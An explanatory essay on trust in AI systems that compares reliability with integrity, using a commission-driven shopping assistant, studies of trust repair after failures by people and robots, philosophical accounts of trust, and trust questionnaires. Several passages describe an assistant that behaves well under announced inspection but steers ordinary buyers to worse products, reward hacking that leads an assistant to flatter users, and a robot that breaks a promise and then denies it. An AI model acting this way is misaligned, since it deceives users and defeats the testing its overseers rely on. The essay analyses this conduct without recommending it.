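Suppose the weight is 0.4, so that the assistant recommends B whenever it has the choice between A and B. If 5 queries in 100 involve that choice, buyers lose $20 on each of the five, or $1 per query on average. Buyers would also lose an average of $1 per query with an honest assistant that ignores commissions but makes a random mistake in 5% of queries, each costing the buyer $20. If checking a recommendation cost $2, a buyer would do best to rely on either assistant without checking.

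If the operator signs up more sellers, so that 40 queries in 100 carry a paid offer, the average loss from the commission-driven assistant rises to $8 per query, while the loss from the honest one stays at $1. The operator has a clear motive to do this, because its commission income rises from 75 cents to $6 per query. The buyer should then check every recommendation, but may not know that anything has changed.

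Making the commission-driven assistant more accurate would not reduce its users' losses either, because it has already judged correctly that A is better for the buyer. Halving the honest assistant's error rate, by contrast, would cut its users' loss from $1 to 50 cents per query.

A good average record still shows roughly what users can expect while the queries, offers and commissions stay the same, whatever the motive behind the errors. An honest assistant that errs in 10% of queries costs its users an average of $2 per query, so they would do better with the commission-driven assistant while paid offers are rare. But the average does not show why the errors happened, so users cannot rely on it to predict what will happen when the operator's incentives change.

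The pattern of the errors is more informative than their number. Suppose 5 of 100 queries carry paid offers and the honest assistant makes 5 mistakes at random. The chance that its mistakes fall on exactly those 5 queries is about one in 75 million. An auditor who knew which queries carried an offer could tell the two assistants apart very quickly, but an ordinary buyer doesn't see the commissions and may never learn that A existed.

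### Why one lie counts for more than one mistake

When people can't see the pattern, they often have to judge a party by a single failure. Their conclusion depends on whether they take it for a mistake or a deception. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains the difference with a psychological model from 1979. In that model, people assume that a skilled person will sometimes perform badly, for lack of effort or opportunity, but that an unskilled person cannot perform well. They therefore treat a single success as strong evidence of skill and a single failure as only weak evidence against it.

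People judge honesty the other way round. They assume that an honest person will not cheat in any situation, but that a dishonest person will behave honestly when it benefits them or when someone is watching. They therefore learn much more about a person's character from a single dishonest act than from honest behaviour. Kim and colleagues observe that one home run makes someone a home run hitter even if they strike out afterwards, while one theft from an employer makes someone an embezzler even if they never steal again.

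An example with invented figures shows that this can be sound reasoning. Suppose that one accountant in ten is incompetent and one in ten is dishonest. Competent accountants make a serious mistake in 5% of tax returns, and incompetent ones in 20%. Honest accountants deliberately falsify 0.1% of returns, perhaps under extreme pressure, and dishonest ones falsify 5%. A client who finds one serious mistake should raise the probability of incompetence from 10% to about 31%, while a client who finds one deliberate falsification should raise the probability of dishonesty from 10% to about 85%.

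Trust also recovers much more slowly after a falsification than after a serious mistake. On these figures, about eight returns without a serious mistake would bring the probability of incompetence back down to 10%, but it would take about 78 honest returns to bring the probability of dishonesty back to that level. Even 78 is optimistic, because a dishonest accountant who knows the client is watching will behave well for a while.

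This reasoning is harder to apply to software. A person who lied once may have acted out of character, but a program that weighs commissions does so for every query and every user. One confirmed case is therefore even stronger evidence about the program than about a person. But a developer can delete the commission from the formula in an afternoon, faster than anyone could change an accountant's character. Whether to trust the assistant afterwards depends mostly on whether to trust the developer.

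Some research suggests that breaches of integrity by machines reduce people's trust more than failures of competence do. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) cites work from 2018 that reached this conclusion about automation.

### Apology and denial between people

Kim and colleagues tested whether this asymmetry also affects how people regain trust. An apology damages trust by confirming guilt, but it also helps restore trust by signalling that the person means to do better. After a mistake, the admission is only weak evidence of a lack of skill, so the apology should do more good than harm. Admitting a dishonest act is very damaging, and a promise to reform does little to reassure people. Kim and colleagues therefore predicted that apology would work better after a failure of competence and denial after a breach of integrity.

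In the first experiment, 200 students played a manager who was hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter mentioned that the applicant had been accused, in her last job, of filing a return that understated a client's capital gains. Some students heard her accused of not knowing the tax code well enough, and others heard her accused of doing it on purpose. She then either took responsibility, apologised and promised that it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. The recruiter had no proof either way.

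The results largely fitted the prediction. Apology generally worked better when the accusation concerned knowledge. When it concerned honesty, students who saw the applicant deny it rather than apologise rated her integrity higher, were more willing to hire her and would have given her more responsibility. The pattern did not appear in ratings of her competence or in a general measure of willingness to take a risk on her.

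A second experiment with 444 students added a ruling from the state accountancy board, which found the applicant either guilty or innocent. The same pattern appeared on four of the five measures even though the students now knew the truth. When the board found her guilty, students trusted her less if she had denied the accusation than if she had apologised, and the opposite was true when it found her innocent.

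When the applicant had deliberately falsified something, however, a guilty applicant who had denied it fared almost as well on most measures as one who had confessed. Kim and colleagues call this tendency irrational because it rewards people for denying what they did. Denials restored trust even though a denial alone is weak evidence of innocence, since a guilty person can deny an accusation as easily as an innocent one.

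Apology and denial both restored some of the lost trust, but generally not all of it, judging by a pilot study in which another 71 students rated the applicant before and after the accusation. *Silence Speaks Volumes*, a follow-up by the same group (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007), found that saying nothing was a poor response to either accusation, because it neither addresses guilt nor signals a wish to do better. According to Fuoli et al., later experiments on trust between people have consistently found the same advantage for denial after breaches of integrity. However, the students in Kim and colleagues' experiments were judging a stranger from one short video and had nothing at stake.

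### Repairing trust in robots

*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) repeated the comparison with a robot. Each of 82 participants played a tablet game against a small humanoid robot, and both sides scored points by shooting asteroids. Occasionally one side received a power-up, which it could use either to blast every asteroid on the screen or to freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Before the third round, the robot promised not to freeze the participant, but it then did so.

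The robot broke its promise by pressing a button. With some participants it immediately exclaimed that it had hit the wrong one, which presented the act as a failure of competence, and with others it cheered, which presented the act as a breach of integrity. After the round, the robot either apologised or denied having pressed the button.

Participants received a power-up of their own in the next round. Freezing the robot earned 58 points on average, compared with 90 for the asteroid blast, so participants who froze it were giving up points to retaliate. They were more likely to retaliate if the robot had cheered or if it had denied pressing the button. In a questionnaire after the game, the effect of apology or denial on trust also depended on how the robot had presented the broken promise.

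Denial therefore led to more retaliation here, although it had helped Kim and colleagues' applicant after an accusation of dishonesty. A likely reason is that the applicant's denial could have been true, whereas participants had just seen the robot freeze their ship. Retaliation in a game is an imperfect measure of trust, since people may retaliate out of annoyance or for fun.

Kox and colleagues object that many experiments on robots and integrity involve behaviour that makes little sense for a machine, such as pursuing money for itself. They designed a more realistic breach of integrity. In a simulated military mission, a partner that was either a virtual human or a robot led participants and warned them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect it or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

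Participants' ratings of the partner's ability recovered whether it explained the harm as an error or as a choice, but their ratings of its benevolence and integrity recovered only when it explained the harm as an error. The results were the same for human and robot partners. The choice served the mission, so it was not selfish. It resembled the shopping assistant's formula, with speed in place of the commission. People can evidently lose trust in a system's integrity because it gives their safety too little weight, even if nobody profits.

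This result gives developers a motive to describe deliberate choices as errors. If a company has designed its assistant to favour paying sellers, it will probably regain more trust by blaming a bug than by telling the truth. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study of robot navigation with a similar result. The robot departed from a person's instructions and then gave one of several explanations. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside circumstances and least when it attributed the failure to its own integrity.

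Research on robots gives less consistent support to Kim and colleagues' advice about when to apologise. Kox and colleagues report that some studies found the same pattern and others the opposite. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews several experiments, notes that an apology in which the robot accepts blame can restore more trust than a denial, and a denial is sometimes worse than no response. Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025) also describe the findings on trust repair as mixed.

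One explanation may be that people do not always classify a machine's failure as clearly as a person's. Zhang (2021) collected 743 observations in an online experiment on robot failures and found a less clear line between breaches of competence and breaches of integrity than research on people would suggest. A wrong tax return is easy to classify when the motive is stated. When a robot does not follow an instruction, observers may be unsure whether it misheard, malfunctioned or followed a rule its makers gave it.

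The evidence on repeated failures is more consistent. According to *WSM-Aware HRI*, apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring perceived ability and integrity as breaches accumulate. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reports that an explanation combined with an apology is among the best responses to a robot's failure. But it also describes an experiment in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than if it had said nothing.

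People have good reason to discount an automated system's promise to be more careful. A person who makes that promise can at least try to keep it, but a shopping assistant that apologises for recommending the wrong headphones will recommend them again to the next buyer unless its developer changes how much weight it gives to commissions.

### Whether faith comes first or last

Researchers also disagree about the order in which the grounds for trust develop. In Rempel and colleagues' account of couples, people first learn to predict what their partner will do. Then, as they get to know the partner's character, they come to see the partner as dependable. Faith comes last, because it goes beyond the evidence and has to sustain the relationship in situations neither partner has faced before.

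The psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in machines develops in the same order. She redefined predictability as the consistency of a machine's actions in a given situation, and dependability as the extent to which operators can rely on the machine as a whole. Faith became the expectation that the machine will perform in future situations for which its past behaviour provides no evidence.

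Muir and Moray (1996) tested this with a simulated pasteurisation plant like Lee and Moray's. Operators rated their overall trust in the plant's automatic pump, along with its predictability, its dependability and their faith in it. Faith best predicted overall trust at the beginning, dependability later and predictability last, which was the reverse of the order Muir had proposed.

Lee and See resolve the conflict by treating performance, process and purpose as kinds of information rather than stages. People base their trust on whatever information they have. New couples know little about each other except how the other behaves, so predictability comes first. Muir and Moray's operators had read what the automation was for before they used it, so they could begin with trust in its purpose. A label seems to have been enough in another case Lee and See cite, where people judged that a television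 set presented as a news specialist offered better content than a general-purpose set.

A later replication found neither order. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant simulation and tested it on 12 male students in Japan, three of whom she excluded because their plants crashed. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage. After the students first used the automatic pump, for example, dependability accounted for 90% of the variation in their trust, compared with 45% for faith and 42% for predictability.

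With only nine participants, this ranking is fragile. The students' ratings of predictability and dependability were also so closely correlated at two of the four stages that their effects are hard to separate. Jieun Lee's students left the pump on automatic about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% for the operators in Muir and Moray's original study. She suggests that people may now be more used to automation, and that her students may have found manual control too difficult. She also lacked some of the original settings, and some of her students did not notice the errors she had built into the plant.

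The two studies also differed on what trust in the pump consisted of. Muir and Moray found that it rested mainly on perceived competence, and that any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that did not affect the plant's output. In Jieun Lee's replication, perceived responsibility was the better predictor in eight of nine conditions. Both qualities were forms of reliability in the replication, so this result is not evidence that people care about a machine's integrity. Competence meant that the pump delivered the flow rate the operator had requested. Responsibility, although the term goes back to the duty in Barber's account, meant that the pump kept the right amount of milk in the main vat.

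The meaning of faith had changed in a similar way. Rempel and colleagues used it to mean confidence that a partner would go on caring, but in Muir and Moray's experiments it meant operators' confidence that a pump would keep working in conditions they had not yet seen. As in the paper mills, nobody stood to gain from a spoiled batch, so the experiments do not show how trust in integrity develops when a system's maker has interests of its own.

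## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Some philosophers think that a machine has no integrity to trust, whatever its maker's interests. They argue that people can rely on a machine, but that trusting one is a category mistake, an error about what kind of thing it is.

These philosophers use "reliance" more broadly than Lee and See, who use it only for behaviour. For the philosophers, relying on something means depending on it because one expects it to act in a certain way. A driver who is confident in the emergency brake and has something at stake therefore trusts it by Lee and See's definition, but merely relies on it by the philosophers'.

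The argument that machines can only be relied on, not trusted, has three premises. People who trust something risk being betrayed by it, whereas people who merely rely on it risk only disappointment. Only a party that is capable of goodwill towards people, or has made a commitment to them, can betray them. Machines are not capable of goodwill and do not make commitments. If all this is true, no machine can betray anyone, and it is a mistake to trust one.

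### Goodwill and commitment

The contrast between betrayal and disappointment owes much to the moral philosopher Annette Baier. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) considers a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and may count on newly appointed guards to frighten off the poisoner. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier writes. The customers have lost their reliance on other people's goodwill. Her other example is the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but they would not have been betrayed, because they had never depended on his goodwill.

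Later philosophers found goodwill too demanding a condition for trust. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional, without expecting any goodwill. Katherine Hawley proposed in 2014 that trust depends on a commitment instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch and lets someone else eat the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague, but has no right to feel betrayed if there are no leftovers one day. If the two have agreed to eat together, the colleague has made a commitment, and the hungry person can reasonably expect an apology.

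Hawley's account also explains distrust. To distrust someone is to believe that they have a commitment but not rely on them to meet it. Someone who never promised to bring lunch is therefore neither trusted nor distrusted to do so. The same is true of a shelf that might not hold a vase, because a shelf has no commitments.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, applies both accounts to AI. He criticises guidelines in which a European Commission expert group held that people should be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. Zanotti and Schiaffonati, in *Keep Trusting*, point out that the European proposal for regulating AI drew on these guidelines, so the proposal's foundations might be unsound if the idea of trustworthy AI makes no sense.

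Ryan grants that people can be confident in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does, but he denies that it can have the motives that trust requires. To act from goodwill, it would have to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, and he argues that a system without feelings cannot be moved by anything. To be bound by a commitment, it would have to understand what it owes and deserve blame for failing, which he argues is possible only for a moral agent. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about medicine, where patients may have to rely on AI systems they cannot trust.

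### Whether the premises hold for AI systems

Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. Many current assistants are much more general, and some plan and carry out long series of actions for their users. Karen Jones, who defends a version of Baier's account, wrote in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted", which allows for trust in a machine that counts as an agent. But greater ability does not by itself give a system feelings, so it does not refute Ryan's point about goodwill.

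His point about commitment is weaker, because Hawley's account does not depend on motives. A person who keeps a promise only out of fear for their reputation has still kept it. An AI assistant can produce the words of a promise, such as that it will ignore advertising. People also react when a machine breaks a promise, as the players in Sebo and colleagues' study did when the robot froze their spaceships. It is harder to say who made the commitment. If the assistant recommends an advertised product after all, it cannot pay compensation or owe anyone an apology, but the company that runs it can.

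Even if a machine's design commits it to doing whatever its designers built it to do, that commitment would not protect buyers from a shopping assistant built to favour paying sellers.

Even if machines cannot betray anyone, they may still fail people in ways other than being unreliable. Ryan discusses a case from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. In the case, Tavani orders the robot to run a red light because his wife urgently needs to get to hospital. It refuses because its job is to protect its passengers. Tavani feels let down, but thinks it would be unfair to call this a betrayal, since the robot's code did not allow it to do otherwise. Ryan agrees and calls the feeling disappointment.

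Tavani's complaint is about the priorities of the robot in this story, which put the rules of the road before his wife's emergency, and not about its driving skill. A chauffeur that misjudged the distance to the kerb would also disappoint him, but for a different reason and with a different remedy. A machine can fail in either way, and how the failure came about determines which kind it was. Whether a passenger may feel betrayed is a separate question that depends on what sort of thing the chauffeur is.

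### Trust in the people behind the machine

Ryan does not object to trusting the people and organisations that make and use AI. He argues that eBay's users rely on the website to work and on its algorithms to suggest related products, but that they trust the company to make sure nobody scams them. According to Manzini and colleagues, other philosophers similarly hold that people can trust an AI system in a derived sense, by trusting those who designed or checked it.

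This explanation suits the shopping assistant well, because its operator can make and break a promise to ignore commissions, and may also have legal duties to customers. The explanation also keeps the blame on the operator. Ryan fears that companies could escape responsibility for harm if people came to see the AI itself as trustworthy or untrustworthy. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) share this concern in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, and describe a relational approach that treats trust in AI as trust in the relationships it mediates, such as those between users, developers and lawmakers.

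A company is not a person either, and Hawley doubted that the difference between trust and reliance applies to groups. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, examines her reasons using the case of the oil company BP, whose negligence in the Deepwater Horizon spill killed 11 workers and angered many people. Some philosophers argue that blaming someone involves wanting them to feel the wrong they have done. A company feels nothing, so on this view anger at BP is more like anger at a broken machine than indignation at a person.

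Bennett thinks this argument has merit, but denies that it rules out trust in groups. A corrupt politician may rely on weak courts to escape punishment, but it would be odd to say that the politician trusts them. This difference between reliance and trust does not depend on whether anyone could properly resent a court. Bennett proposes that to trust a group is to rely on it because of a favourable judgement of its commitments and its capacity to act on them. If he is right, a party that feels nothing can still deserve trust, and Ryan's argument from feelings is much weaker against machines too, though the argument from commitments remains.

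Trust in the makers of AI systems also has limits because the systems do not always do what their makers intend. Manzini and colleagues point out that these systems learn from experience instead of following hand-written instructions, and can depart from the goals of both users and developers. In reward hacking, for instance, a system finds a way to score well in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

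Suppose a company that takes no commissions trains its shopping assistant on the ratings that buyers give immediately after a purchase. The assistant may learn to praise whatever a buyer already prefers, because people tend to rate agreement highly. Some of these buyers will end up with uncomfortable headphones, although the company meant well. Ryan would hold the company responsible, just as he holds a car manufacturer responsible for a crash that its self-driving software causes. But even a buyer who rightly trusts the company's intentions would be wrong to trust the assistant's advice.

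Nguyen makes a similar point about climbing ropes. A climber deciding whether to use a rope after years of wear needs to know whether that particular rope will hold, and the manufacturer's good intentions do not settle that.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen goes further and rejects the assumption that people can trust only agents. In one sense of the word, trusting something means having "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do what one depends on it to do. A novice climber who keeps testing the rope and worrying about it relies on it without trusting it in this sense. An experienced climber relies on the rope just as much but also trusts it, and so thinks only about the climb.

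This attitude consists of two dispositions. The climber tends to accept immediately that the rope will hold and to turn aside questions about whether to accept it. Strong evidence, such as a visible cut in the rope, can overcome both dispositions, but ordinary doubts do not. Nguyen compares the attitude to a resolution, which people protect from constant reconsideration, and argues that people need such fixed points because they cannot think about everything at once.

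A person can lose the attitude without changing their beliefs about others. After a head-on collision with a driver who had lost control, Nguyen thought no worse of the average driver's goodwill and depended on other drivers as much as before, but could not stop worrying about them.

Nguyen also answers the argument from betrayal. People who have been through an earthquake sometimes say the ground betrayed them, and others say the same of a failing memory or a shaking hand. Nguyen explains that these people had made such things part of their own thinking and acting, so the failure feels like a failure of part of themselves. Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside trust in agents, and does not claim that the ground deserves moral criticism.

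Other philosophers argue that trust extends beyond people. In *Hinge trust*, Coliva (2025) describes a basic trust in people, objects, surroundings and one's own senses, which comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. On this view, trust is not reliance plus goodwill or commitment.

The unquestioning attitude fits the *Royal Majesty*, whose officers had stopped asking whether the GPS was right. But it does not distinguish trust in reliability from trust in integrity. A buyer who has stopped questioning a shopping assistant no longer asks whether its product information is accurate or who funds it. Nguyen's account makes sense of trust in machines, but it does not show that machines have integrity.

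### What people's behaviour can show

People treat some machines as more than tools. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, describe an American couple who sued Google after its navigation app led them into a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers injured and robbed them. The app had never claimed to protect anyone from crime. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis argue that people should rely on voice assistants but not trust them, and try to explain why people still talk of trust. These assistants do so many things that it is hard to say exactly what people rely on them for. They also converse like people and usually answer without any sign of doubt.

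To explain the effect of conversation, they draw on the philosopher Richard Holton, who held that to trust someone is to take a "participant stance" towards them, treating them as a person who acts freely and can deserve praise or blame. Users sometimes take this stance towards a voice assistant and at other times treat it as an object. Manzini and colleagues add that many people who know that an AI system is not a moral agent still experience their relationship with it as one of trust. They think the objection neglects this evidence.

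The evidence shows that people can trust a machine, but not that the machine deserves their trust. In the same way, a child can really be afraid of a monster under the bed that does not exist. Ryan can therefore accept these observations and call the trust misplaced. Tallant argues in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t* that people really do trust inanimate objects, and the title separates whether they can from whether they should.

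If an assistant's friendly manner makes people confide in it or stop checking its advice, a company can take advantage of them whether or not "trust" is the right word for their attitude. Manzini and colleagues consider this a reason to keep using the word for AI, because it draws attention to people who are vulnerable to misuse of a technology they have come to trust.

### Integrity as reliability at a wider task

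Another reply is that machines have no motives, so trust in their integrity is only trust in their reliability at a wider task. A shopping assistant's narrow task is to compare products, and its wider task is to serve the user. On this reductive view, an assistant that favours sellers who pay is unreliable at serving the user, just as an automatic brake that fails to detect pedestrians is unreliable at stopping the car.

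This resembles what Ryan calls the rational account of trust, which treats trust as a prediction about what the other party will do, regardless of motive. Ryan says this is only reliance, while the philosopher Paul Faulkner counts it as a real kind of trust, which he calls predictive trust. Faulkner agrees that its failure can cause only disappointment, so this part of the dispute is mainly about whether to use the word "trust".

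The reductive view is right that users are affected by what a machine does, not by anything it might feel. If an assistant gave every buyer the best advice regardless of what sellers paid or who was watching, buyers would gain nothing from learning that it also wished them well. The view is also practical, because researchers can test how a system behaves but would struggle to test for goodwill.

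The assistant that posts false complaints to get a refund, however, serves its user but lacks integrity, so the wider task would have to be something like serving the user within acceptable principles. That is harder to measure than braking, because anyone can see whether a car stopped in time, but people may reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot serves a lonely user by talking for another hour.

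A more serious problem is that behaviour can depend on incentives and on the chance of being caught. Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Their experience gives them grounds to predict that he will keep treating them well, but they should expect worse if the law changes or if he is somewhere nobody would report him. In Baier's milder case, customers can trust the shopkeeper to want them unharmed, at least as long as this does not get in the way of higher profits.

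Software can follow the same logic without fearing anything. Suppose an operator programs its shopping assistant to recommend a worse product whenever the commission is larger than the expected penalty. The commission is $15, and being caught costs the operator $3,000 in fines and refunds. If q is the chance of being caught, the assistant recommends the worse product when

15 > 3,000 × q,

which means whenever q is below 0.5%. In an announced inspection, q is close to 1, so the assistant recommends the better product. An ordinary buyer cannot see the commission and has perhaps one chance in 1,000 of exposing it. The expected penalty is then only $3, so the assistant recommends the worse one.

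An inspector who runs 300 announced tests of the assistant will find no failures and may conclude from the rule of three that the failure rate is below 1%. That is true of announced tests, but with ordinary buyers the assistant fails whenever a worse product pays the commission. Running 3,000 announced tests would lower the estimate to 0.1% without revealing anything more about ordinary buyers.

A defender of the reductive view can answer that the inspector tested the software under the wrong conditions. Reliability always depends on conditions. An emergency brake that works by day may fail at night, and nobody concludes from this that brakes need integrity too. The inspector should therefore use testers whom the software cannot tell apart from real buyers.

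This answer is correct as far as it goes, but it gives up much of what made the reduction attractive. An engineer who tests the brake does not change how dark it is, whereas the operator's formula makes the assistant behave better for inspectors. To choose the right test conditions for the assistant, an inspector has to ask who gains from a bad recommendation, how much they gain and what the software can detect about its audience, none of which an engineer has to ask when testing a brake. Integrity may therefore be reliability across every incentive and every level of scrutiny, but an ordinary record of reliability covers only a few of these conditions.

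### Trustworthiness without motives

Zanotti (2025) argues in *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* that people's actual trust should be neither the focus of AI ethics nor the goal of responsible design. One of his reasons is that trust depends on contextual and non-rational factors that may have little to do with how trustworthy a system is. For instance, a warmer voice might raise buyers' trust in a shopping assistant without improving its recommendations.

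This is sound advice for designers, since trust that rises without any improvement in the system may become overtrust. Users cannot set the question of trust aside so easily, because they still have to decide whether to follow the system's advice. Zanotti's position also conflicts with that of Ryan, who holds that only something capable of being trusted can be trustworthy, and so rejects "trustworthy AI" as well. Anyone who wants to call machines trustworthy has to explain what trustworthiness consists of when there are no motives behind the behaviour.

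Reliability can be assessed without assuming that a system has motives, because an error rate involves none. A system can also lack integrity without having motives, if its output depends on something that competes with the user's interests or with acceptable principles, and greater skill would not remove this dependence. A better camera would fix an invoice program that misreads smudged digits, but greater accuracy would not fix the commission-driven assistant. It would not fix the assistant trained on buyers' ratings either, even though nobody intended that assistant to flatter its users, because a more skilful version would flatter them more effectively.

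This criterion does not require the assistant to want anything. In principle, an auditor could apply it by changing only the commission or the apparent chance of detection and seeing whether the recommendation changes. To detect the flattering assistant, the auditor would instead have to change only the buyer's stated preference.

However, examining the system alone is not always enough to decide whether to trust it. A program that predicts the highest price each customer will accept could, with equal accuracy, help a charity offer discounts to people who need them or help a shop overcharge its customers. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that distrust can be justified when the social context gives people good reason to believe that a system is being used against their interests, and that its design alone should not reassure them. *On the Relationship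 Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats trustworthiness as a property of a network in which people still play a fundamental role, rather than of the artefact alone.

Integrity in this sense requires less than the integrity of a person. It involves no conscience, and a machine that lacks it has not wronged anyone in the way a dishonest adviser has. A buyer who discovers the commission has good reason to resent the assistant's operator, rather than the assistant, but should still stop following the assistant's advice.

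## Whether people keep the two kinds of trust apart

A shopping assistant's reliability and its integrity can differ widely without its users noticing. Researchers mostly use questionnaires to study what users notice, and many of these combine the two kinds of trust in a single score.

### One score or several

The trust in automation scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 is one of the most widely used measures. Respondents rate a system on 12 statements. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (Miller, 2022) describes these statements as ranging from deceit to reliability to integrity. The scale has no subscales, as Everett and colleagues point out in their comparison of trust measures. Agreeing with "The system is reliable" therefore raises the same total as agreeing with "The system has integrity".

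Malle and Ullman's 2021 measure of trust in robots has 16 items in four subscales. The reliability and capability subscales, with items such as "can count on" and "skilled", measure performance trust. The sincerity and ethicality subscales, with items such as "authentic" and "has integrity", measure moral trust.

Suppose that two shoppers, Ana and Ben, rate the same shopping assistant from 1 to 7 on one item from each subscale.

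| Item | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Can count on | 6 | 2 |
| Skilled | 7 | 3 |
| Authentic | 3 | 7 |
| Has integrity | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 18 |
| Average for performance | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Average for morality | 2.5 | 6.5 |

Ana thinks the assistant is good at comparing products but suspects that it favours sellers who pay. Ben thinks it is honest but often wrong. A more accurate model would address only Ben's complaint, and ending commissions would address only Ana's. A company that sees only the total of 18 cannot tell which change its users want. If it upgraded the model and began taking commissions in the same month, its users might move from Ben's answers to Ana's, and the company could miss this large change because the total stayed the same.

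Separate scores measure only perceived trustworthiness, so they do not show whether Ana or Ben is right. Miller argues that a rise in trust means nothing unless researchers know how trustworthy the system is, so they should vary its trustworthiness themselves. By the same logic, to find out whether people can tell an inaccurate assistant from a dishonest one, researchers need to vary accuracy and honesty separately, then check that reliability ratings change with accuracy and integrity ratings with honesty.

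Many questionnaires could not detect a difference between the two kinds of trust. Everett and colleagues compare 12 scales and count only six as having items on both performance and morality. One of the others has three items, including "I am confident in the AI assistant" and "The AI assistant is reliable". Its Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people's answers to a scale's items agree more closely, is 0.97. Three ways of asking nearly the same question are bound to get similar answers, yet researchers often treat a high alpha as a sign of quality. In Malle and Ullman's measure, alpha is 0.92 for both performance subscales but only 0.79 for sincerity and 0.81 for ethicality. A researcher who picks a scale for its high alpha may therefore choose one that omits morality.

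Items about a system's purpose can also seem to measure integrity when they do not. One scale follows Lee and See's division into performance, process and purpose, and its purpose items include "The system is programmed specifically to complete this task". Everett and colleagues note that these items concern whether developers designed the system for a specific purpose, not whether that purpose is good. An item from another scale, stating that the system will act in the respondent's best interest, comes closer to measuring trust in integrity.

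### Which answers go together

Factor analysis is a statistical method that finds groups of questions that each person tends to answer similarly. It attributes the answers in each group to an underlying factor. A question's loading on a factor, usually between 0 and 1, shows how closely the answers to that question follow the factor.

Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, used this method on an April 2021 survey of 640 American adults. They wrote statements about "smart technologies" to cover the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model: benevolence, integrity and competence. The answers formed only two groups. All six statements about benevolence and integrity, such as that smart technologies "care about our well-being" or are truthful, loaded at 0.60 or more on one factor, which they call human-like trust. The five statements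 about competence loaded at 0.76 or more on the other, which they call functionality trust.

The respondents evidently did not separate goodwill from honesty, which supports treating both as trust in integrity. But they may have had no reason to, because the survey asked about smart technologies in general. They might have answered differently about the two if asked about an assistant that posts false complaints to win its user a refund.

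The results also suggest that reliability belongs with competence, although some earlier researchers had treated it as the counterpart of integrity in a person, since both involve consistency. In this survey, the statement that smart technologies are reliable loaded at 0.92 on functionality trust, the competence factor, and hardly at all on human-like trust. The least clear-cut statement was that smart technologies keep their commitments and deliver on their promises, which loaded at 0.60 on human-like trust and 0.29 on functionality trust. This makes sense, because either incompetence or dishonesty can lead to a broken promise.

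The two factors were distinct, but scores on them were closely related, with a correlation of 0.75. Scores on one account for about 56% of the variation in scores on the other, so few respondents can have resembled Ana or Ben. Some of this overlap may come from the questionnaire, since every statement was favourable to the technology and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Some may also come from a reasonable belief that companies which make good products treat their customers well.

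Everett and colleagues cite a study of a chatbot in which perceived ability, benevolence and integrity formed a single factor of trustworthiness. That result need not conflict with the survey, because when two groups of answers are so closely related, one broader factor can describe most of what they share.

Choung and colleagues found that both kinds of trust predicted whether people intended to use smart technologies, with trust in functionality a slightly stronger predictor. But they tested the two in separate statistical models, so the result does not show that each predicts intention after accounting for the other. Claessens and Everett provide better evidence from a study of 20 AI systems. Perceived performance and perceived morality both predicted overall trust, although their relative weight varied from system to system.

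### Inferring morality from intelligence

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett tested whether people infer one quality from the other, which a correlation in a survey does not show. In nine preregistered experiments with 3,895 people in total, they changed what people believed about one quality and measured what those people then believed about the other.

The four pilot studies all concerned AI. In one, people who read experts' optimistic accounts of how intelligent AI would become expected future AI to be more moral than did people who read pessimistic accounts. Another presented an AI's role in a vaccine research breakthrough as evidence of its intelligence. Myers and Everett acknowledge that this was a flaw, because readers might have called the AI moral for helping to make a vaccine. The main studies therefore described intelligence in general terms.

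In the first of these, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. They were told to assume that experts had correctly found Tom or OmegaAI to be extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected Tom or OmegaAI to be. People who read about high intelligence gave higher morality ratings. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.11, which means that the description accounted for 11% of the variation in morality ratings once the study's other factors were set aside.

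Another 739 people rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough. In one version, Tom took a pill that raised his intelligence from very low to superhuman, or an advance in machine learning did the same for OmegaAI. The rise in intelligence increased ratings of morality by 0.22 points for Tom and about 1.1 points for OmegaAI. When the breakthrough instead made them more moral, ratings of intelligence rose by 0.55 points for Tom and about 1 point for OmegaAI.

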